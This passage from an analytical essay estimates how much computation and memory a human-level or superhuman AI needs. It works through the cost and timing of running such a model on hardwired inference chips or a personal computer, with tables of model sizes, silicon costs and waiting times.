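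A hardwired chip would avoid both difficulties, since its weights don't move, which removes the impossible bandwidth requirement, and a design like TOM needs no circuit for a weight of zero. But if the AI needs a separate weight for each synapse, the chip must have silicon for all 100 trillion of them, which would cost $4.5 million.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, assumed 68 trillion connections, each stored in one byte and updated 1,000 times a second. He estimated that this would require 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and 68 terabytes of memory, and would cost perhaps $50 million. His update rate is at least 1,000 times Carlsmith's firing rate, so his estimate of operations is probably far too high, but the memory figure doesn't depend on that rate. Byrnes replied that existing models recognise speech, describe images and control robots with a tiny fraction of 68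 terabytes.

Another complaint is that Byrnes assumed his conclusion, because his figure takes for granted that a 2022 language model already contained everything needed for human-level language. Progress since then has favoured his estimate. Qwen 3.8 27B has less than a sixth of GPT-3's weights and is far more capable, so 12.5 gigabytes can clearly hold much more ability than models showed at the time, though this doesn't establish that it can hold the abilities of someone like John von Neumann.

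### A computer from 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thinks general intelligence needs far less computing power than the brain has. In a conversation quoted by Byrnes, he says he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got it running on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take a hundred or a thousand years. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

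One objection is that vision requires at least a few operations on every pixel. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second contains 9.2 million pixels a second, so a 90-megahertz processor of the mid-1990s would have about ten clock cycles for each pixel, and a 286 would have about one. A system that only read text would not have this problem.

Memory is a harder limit to get around. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, enough for 32 million 4-bit weights. That is less than 1/200 of the 7 billion taken earlier as a rough minimum. Byrnes suspects the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes to be enough. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* makes a similar argument about smaller machines. It calculates that if a program describes each word with 100 one-byte numbers, 512 kilobytes can hold only about 5,000 words, a quarter of a typical human vocabulary, with no room left for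 anything else.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more moderate case in 2018. A program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than any person. Science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but Christiano thinks nobody knows how much better. An intelligence designed for science might outperform people at it even if it were no smarter than a crow. Byrnes checked the chess claim and found it plausible, because a superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

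But chess is a weak guide to science. Its rules fit on a page, and a program can play itself millions of times to learn what works. An AI scientist has to know a great deal about the world and often can't check its ideas without an experiment. Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that the brain's size is a minimum, but it doesn't provide a smaller estimate.

### Much higher estimates

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a much higher figure than Byrnes. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, Anthony Aguirre (2019) asked them how many operations a second a system would need to match human intelligence at a comparable speed. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10¹⁷, or 3,000 times his own limit. The question is now titled *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (Metaculus, 2019), and the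 median of 126 forecasts is 1.6 × 10¹⁷. This median is weak evidence of the true figure because the forecasts vary so widely, with the middle half running from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁹.

Byrnes suspects that many forecasters were picturing a different system from the one he has in mind. The question's standard for human parity is much lower than von Neumann's ability, so a very large and inefficient language model might meet it. He expects an AI as capable as von Neumann to require new ideas that would also make it more efficient.

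Aguirre used physics to defend high estimates of the brain's computing power. He would be surprised if evolution had not brought the brain's energy efficiency to within about a factor of 100 of Landauer's bound. By Carlsmith's calculation, the brain would then perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁹ eight-bit operations a second. Byrnes gives the claim little weight, because neurons spend much of their energy on things other than computing. For example, a spike uses energy all the way along a nerve fibre, but only moves a signal.

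The next table shows what each estimate would mean for chips that worked like the HC1 at full speed.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Number of HC1 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 0.04 | 7.5 W |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 0.4 | 75 W |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 4 | 750 W |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 370 | 75 kW |
| Metaculus, current median | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 590 | 120 kW |
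| Brain near the physical limit | 10¹⁹ | 37,000 | 7.5 MW |

A desktop can remove about 450 watts of heat. If chips become 29 to 40% more efficient each year, hardware matching Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would come within that limit in about two years, and hardware matching his high-end estimate would do so in 15 to 20 years. If Aguirre's estimate is right, a personal computer might never be enough, since even chips at the estimated practical limit of current transistor technology would draw about 2 kilowatts to match it.

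### What the brain does not show

The brain proves that physics allows human-level intelligence on 20 watts, but not that anyone will find the algorithm, or that an algorithm suited to neurons will run equally well on silicon. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create. Byrnes assumes he already knows how to build the AI, so his 75% is a conditional probability. Someone who gave a 40% chance that researchers would find and publish such an algorithm by 2040 would multiply the two and get 30% for the gaming PC by 2043.

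The difficulty of the search depends partly on how much of the brain's ability evolution built in. Some researchers think evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers will need a long time to match. Byrnes thinks a small team that understood the main principles could find the necessary design by trial and error, though nobody has found it yet.

Today's models already appear to use less arithmetic than the brain. Kimi K3 does about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second when it writes 100 tokens a second, a fifth of Byrnes's limit. Its storage is 112 times his first limit and 14 times his revised one, but it has a thirty-sixth as many weights as the brain has synapses. This pattern fits the possibility that worries Byrnes most, that researchers miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. It fits equally well with the view that he underestimated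 how much an intelligent system has to store.

The brain also keeps learning while it works, and Byrnes considers updating the weights during use "absolutely critical for real AGI". A hardwired chip can update only the weights in a small adapter. If he is right, his argument supports the gaming PC, or a chip with rewritable weights, much more than it supports mask ROM.

The other difference is that one brain holds one person's knowledge, while a system that matches top experts in nearly every field needs the knowledge of many people. Byrnes's guesses give a rough estimate of the memory needed. If GPT-3's 100 gigabytes hold 100 times as much written knowledge as one person has, adding them to the rest of a 10-gigabyte brain makes about 110 gigabytes, or roughly 220 billion weights at 4 bits. Some of that could be stored on an ordinary drive, but GPT-3's knowledge was much shallower than an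 expert's.

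## Estimate the cost for a superhuman system

Nobody knows how many weights a superhuman system will have. The estimates based on the brain go as low as 25 billion, but the strongest models in use today are much larger, so their sizes are a more cautious starting point.

### How large the strongest models are

The largest open models have grown quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 1 trillion weights, and Kimi K3, released about a year later, has 2.8 trillion. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that the previous Chinese leaders, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, have 1.6 trillion each, and that MiniMax was planning a model with 2.7 trillion. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company released the model in October.

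Only outside estimates are available for the size of closed models. One method infers size from how fast the developer serves the model and how much it charges, since a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware. Epoch AI used this method to estimate the size of GPT-4o. Epoch also estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has about 400 billion weights, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know the hardware or how many users share it.

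Li instead uses the test of obscure facts described earlier. Open models' scores rise predictably with their size, so a closed model's score can be converted into an estimate:

| Model | Score | Estimated weights | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
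| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

The method passes one easy check. It estimates that GLM-5.2, which Li did not use to fit the line, has about 1 trillion weights, and the true figure is 753 billion. But only two of the open models used for the fit have more than a trillion weights, so the largest estimates are mostly extrapolation. The estimate for Opus 4.8 is almost certainly too low, because that model often refuses to answer.

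Li's first version estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and got about 1.5 trillion. The original scoring subtracted points for wrong answers but rounded negative scores up to zero, which mostly helped small models because they guess a lot. That made accuracy seem to rise more slowly with size, so a high score implied an enormous model. Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li's current version no longer subtracts points for wrong answers and removes 89 questions. Benjamin and Lawrence claim only that the result depends too much on the choice of method, not that 1.5 trillion is the true size.

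Two other methods may eventually narrow the range. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang et al., 2026) combines details of a model's output with the time the model takes to produce its first token. On open models with more than 3 billion weights, its size estimates were off by 53% or less on average. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives a model's minimum size from how well it continues well-known texts. Some developers' models seem to have grown a lot between generations, while others have stayed under a strict size limit.

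The largest open models clearly grew in 2025 and 2026, after a period when leading models shrank. The trend for closed models is less clear. Li estimates that OpenAI's standard models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 were smaller than GPT-5, and that GPT-5.5 was more than twice as large. A trillion weights is therefore an ordinary size for a strong model in late 2026, and 10 trillion is within the range for the largest.

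### The cost at three sizes

The next table shows the estimated cost for models with 30 billion, 1 trillion and 10 trillion weights. The smallest is close in size to Qwen 3.8 27B and to the lowest brain-based estimate. Each chip is similar to the HC1, holding 8 billion weights on 815 square millimetres, and costs $359 plus $50 for packaging. Memory costs $17.50 per gigabyte, and the board, power supply and case cost $150.

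| | Calculation | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | weights ÷ 8 billion, rounded up | 4 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Silicon area | chips × 815 mm² | 3,260 mm² | 101,875 mm² | 1.02 m² |
| Silicon cost | chips × $359 | $1,436 | $44,875 | $448,750 |
| KV cache at 131,072 tokens | bytes per token × tokens | 1.8 GB | 3.3 GB | 6.6 GB |
| Unit cost | silicon + packaging + memory + $150 | $1,820 | $51,300 | $511,500 |
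| Price at a 40% margin | unit cost ÷ 0.6 | $3,030 | $85,600 | $852,500 |
| One-time cost | see below | $69 million | $462 million | $3.4 billion |
| Per machine, 100,000 sold | one-time cost ÷ 100,000 | $690 | $4,620 | $34,000 |
| Per machine, 1 million sold | one-time cost ÷ 1,000,000 | $69 | $462 | $3,400 |
| Power at 100 tokens a second | arithmetic + leakage | 15 W | 360 W | 2,400 W |
| Shortfall | silicon cost ÷ $1,000 | 1.4 | 45 | 449 |

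The cache row assumes a compact design like Muse Glimmer's for the smallest model and one like Kimi K3's for the middle one. For the largest, it assumes twice as much cache per token as K3, which is a guess. To write 100 tokens a second at full context, the machine has to read the whole cache 100 times a second, which takes 180 to 660 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The two larger machines could spread the cache over the SRAM of their many chips.

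The first two one-time costs are the estimates in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* for models of 32 billion and 1 trillion weights. The third is a linear extrapolation from that paper's figures for 671 billion and 1 trillion weights. It could be far off, because nobody has designed anything close to the third model's size.

The machines use power for arithmetic and lose power to current leaking through the ROM. At the HC1's 12 millijoules per token, arithmetic takes 0.15 watts per billion active weights. That comes to 4.5 watts for a conventional 30-billion-weight model, 5 watts for a model with as many active weights as Kimi K2, and 56 watts for a 10-trillion-weight model with K3's proportion of active weights. The table's leakage figures are based on the simulated TOM chip and assume that only two layers are switched on at a time, out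 of 60 in the smaller models and 90 in the largest. If every layer stayed on, the machines would leak about 320 watts, 11 kilowatts and 107 kilowatts, respectively.

The shortfall compares the cost of the silicon with a budget of $1,000. A machine with $1,000 of silicon would sell for about $2,200, within the price range of a personal computer, before adding its share of the one-time cost. The 30-billion machine nearly meets the silicon budget today. The $150 estimate for the board and case is far too low for a cabinet of 1,250 chips, but correcting it would hardly change the total.

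### How long until it fits

Two things reduce the shortfall each year: silicon that stores a weight more cheaply, and new models that reach the same ability with fewer weights. Their yearly rates multiply:

waiting time in years = log(shortfall) ÷ log(hardware rate × model rate)

For a trillion weights at the central rates, the steps are:

1. The hardware rate is 1.15 and the model rate is 2, so the shortfall falls by a factor of 1.15 × 2 = 2.3 a year.
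2. The logarithm of 44.9 is 1.652, and the logarithm of 2.3 is 0.362.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 4.6 years.

By then, a model with the same ability would need about 42 billion weights, and storing each billion would cost about $24 instead of $45. Storing the whole model would therefore cost about $1,000, which matches the budget.

| | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware rate | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
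| Model rate | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Combined yearly rate | 1.31 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Wait for 30 billion weights | 1.3 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |
| Wait for 1 trillion | 14 years | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |
| Wait for 10 trillion | 22 years | 7.3 years | 3.7 years |

None of these cases reaches the minimum of 7 billion weights. The estimates of long waits are the least reliable, because they assume both rates hold for well over a decade.

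### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the 4.6-year wait for a trillion weights.

| Input | Changed to | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Model rate | 1.25 or 4 | 10.5 or 2.5 |
| Starting size | 10 trillion or 30 billion | 7.3 or 0.4 |
| Defects per square centimetre | 0.2 or 0.05 | 5.6 or 4.1 |
| Silicon budget | $500 or $2,000 | 5.4 or 3.7 |
| Hardware rate | 1.05 or 1.30 | 5.1 or 4.0 |
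| Weights per chip | 20 billion from the start | 3.5 |
| Storage | desktop memory at $8.70 per billion weights | 2.6 |

The estimate depends far more on how fast models shrink and how large they are at the start than on anything about the chip. If models stopped shrinking, better hardware alone would take 27 years to make up the shortfall.

Each tenfold increase in starting size adds 2.8 years at the central rates and 8.5 years at the slow rates. Estimates disagree on whether GPT-5.5 has 1.5 or 4.7 trillion weights, but the difference changes the result by only 1.4 years at the central rates.

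The two most important inputs, the size of the first superhuman system and how quickly its successors shrink, are probably also correlated. If superhuman ability depends on storing a huge amount of knowledge, the first system will be large and its successors will shrink slowly, which makes the 22-year case more likely. If it depends mostly on reasoning, and the system can look facts up, the first system could be small and its successors could shrink quickly. The central case may not describe either of these scenarios.

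The last row of the table shows a risk in building a hardwired chip. Even at the prices of the 2026 shortage, enough desktop memory for a trillion weights would come within the $1,000 budget two years before the hardwired silicon did. An ordinary computer would also need a processor and enough bandwidth, so it would cost more than the memory alone and probably run more slowly than the hardwired chip, but its owner could replace the model with a better one.

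### The wait is not a date

The formula gives the time between the first superhuman system and one that fits a cheap chip. It doesn't say when the first system will exist, or whether it ever will. The two have to be added:

date of the cheap machine = date of the first superhuman system + waiting time

The table also uses 2026 silicon prices. Chips will keep improving while developers work on the first system, so the remaining wait shortens by about two months for each year the system arrives after 2026. If a 1-trillion-weight system appeared in 2031, the central estimate of the wait would be about 3.7 years instead of 4.6.

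The first superhuman system is unlikely to be compact, so its size could fall quickly at first. But its developer may keep the weights and methods secret, and a chip maker would then have to wait until someone else trains an equally capable model and is willing to sell it. Making the chip would take at least another two months, even by Taalas's own estimate.

### If it takes many copies

The estimate assumes that one running copy is superhuman. Perhaps only a large team of copies would be, just as a research institute can do things that none of its scientists could do alone.

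Hardwired chips would handle many copies of a model fairly well, because all the copies can use the same weight circuits. Each copy still needs its own cache and uses additional power. A hundred copies of the 30-billion-parameter model, each writing 100 tokens a second, would use about 450 watts for arithmetic, roughly what a desktop can cool. With full contexts, their caches would need 180 gigabytes of memory, costing about $3,150, and the machine would have to read 18,000 gigabytes a second, more than OpenAI's Jalapeño can. With only 4,000 tokens of context each, the caches would shrink to about 13.5 gigabytes and the traffic to about 1,350 gigabytes a second. (The caches don't shrink in proportion to the context, because three-quarters of the layers in a design like Muse Glimmer's hold the latest 2,048 tokens in either case.) Memory as fast as an RTX 5090's could support a hundred copies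 with these shorter contexts or about ten with full contexts, so a desktop could run a large team only on short tasks.

Some evidence suggests that extra computation can substitute for extra weights. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models for harder problems. In Li's test, three of the four Pro versions scored within about a point of the standard model, so they seem to store about the same number of facts. Li suggests that their advantage comes from further training and more computation per answer. If so, a fast chip could provide the extra computation per answer without more silicon for weights.

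In the same paper, models that share weights tend to give the same wrong answers about obscure facts, while separately trained models agree on their mistakes much less often. (Benjamin and Lawrence did not check this part of the paper.) A hundred identical copies would therefore be poor at catching each other's factual errors. Ten different 30-billion-parameter models might do better, but they would need 40 chips and about $14,400 of silicon, which raises the central estimate of the wait from 0.4 to 3.2 years. These results don't show how large a team superhuman work would need.

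### If it has to keep learning

Byrnes's requirement that an AI update its weights during use is a more serious problem for hardwired chips, whose weights are fixed. Without such updates, an AI would be like a person who couldn't learn on the job and so would struggle after the first few weeks.

Current models mostly gain lasting knowledge when their developers train a new version. Li gives the example of Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but produced false names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 19 real ones, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year. A hardwired chip would get none of these later improvements, although a search tool could supply many of the facts.

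An adapter could store some of what the system learns. Suppose the system learns as fast as the person in Byrnes's cross-check, who permanently stores 100 bits a second, and each adapter weight holds 2 bits. An adapter with 0.22% as many weights as the model, like BitROM's, would fill up in 15 days on the 30-billion-parameter model and in about 17 months on the 1-trillion-parameter one. Rewritable memory is cheap enough to make the adapter many times larger, so storage alone doesn't rule out continual learning.

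Learning on the chip is harder. The usual training method sends errors backwards through the model's weights, and a chip wired only for the forward calculation can't do that. The machine would need extra circuits or a second copy of the weights in ordinary memory. Nobody has shown that an adapter can hold what a model learns from years of experience, and Li cites a study in which models lost facts during further training. A fixed base model would at least protect the original knowledge, since the owner could always remove a bad adapter.

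*CHIPSMORE* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps the main weights in resistive memory, which stores numbers as electrical resistance and holds them without power, and puts the adapters in SRAM beside it. The design treats the main weights as fixed while the model runs, but this kind of memory can be rewritten, so an owner might be able to install a new model every few months. That would solve the problem of updates but wouldn't let the model learn from every task.

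If all the weights have to change during use, they can't be hardwired in mask ROM, and the machine needs ordinary memory. A common training method takes about 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte for running a 4-bit model. A trillion weights would need 16,000 gigabytes, costing about $280,000. At the central rates, that cost would take 6.8 years to fall within a $1,000 memory budget, compared with 2.6 years for a machine that only runs the model. Continual learning could therefore delay a cheap superhuman machine by about four years.
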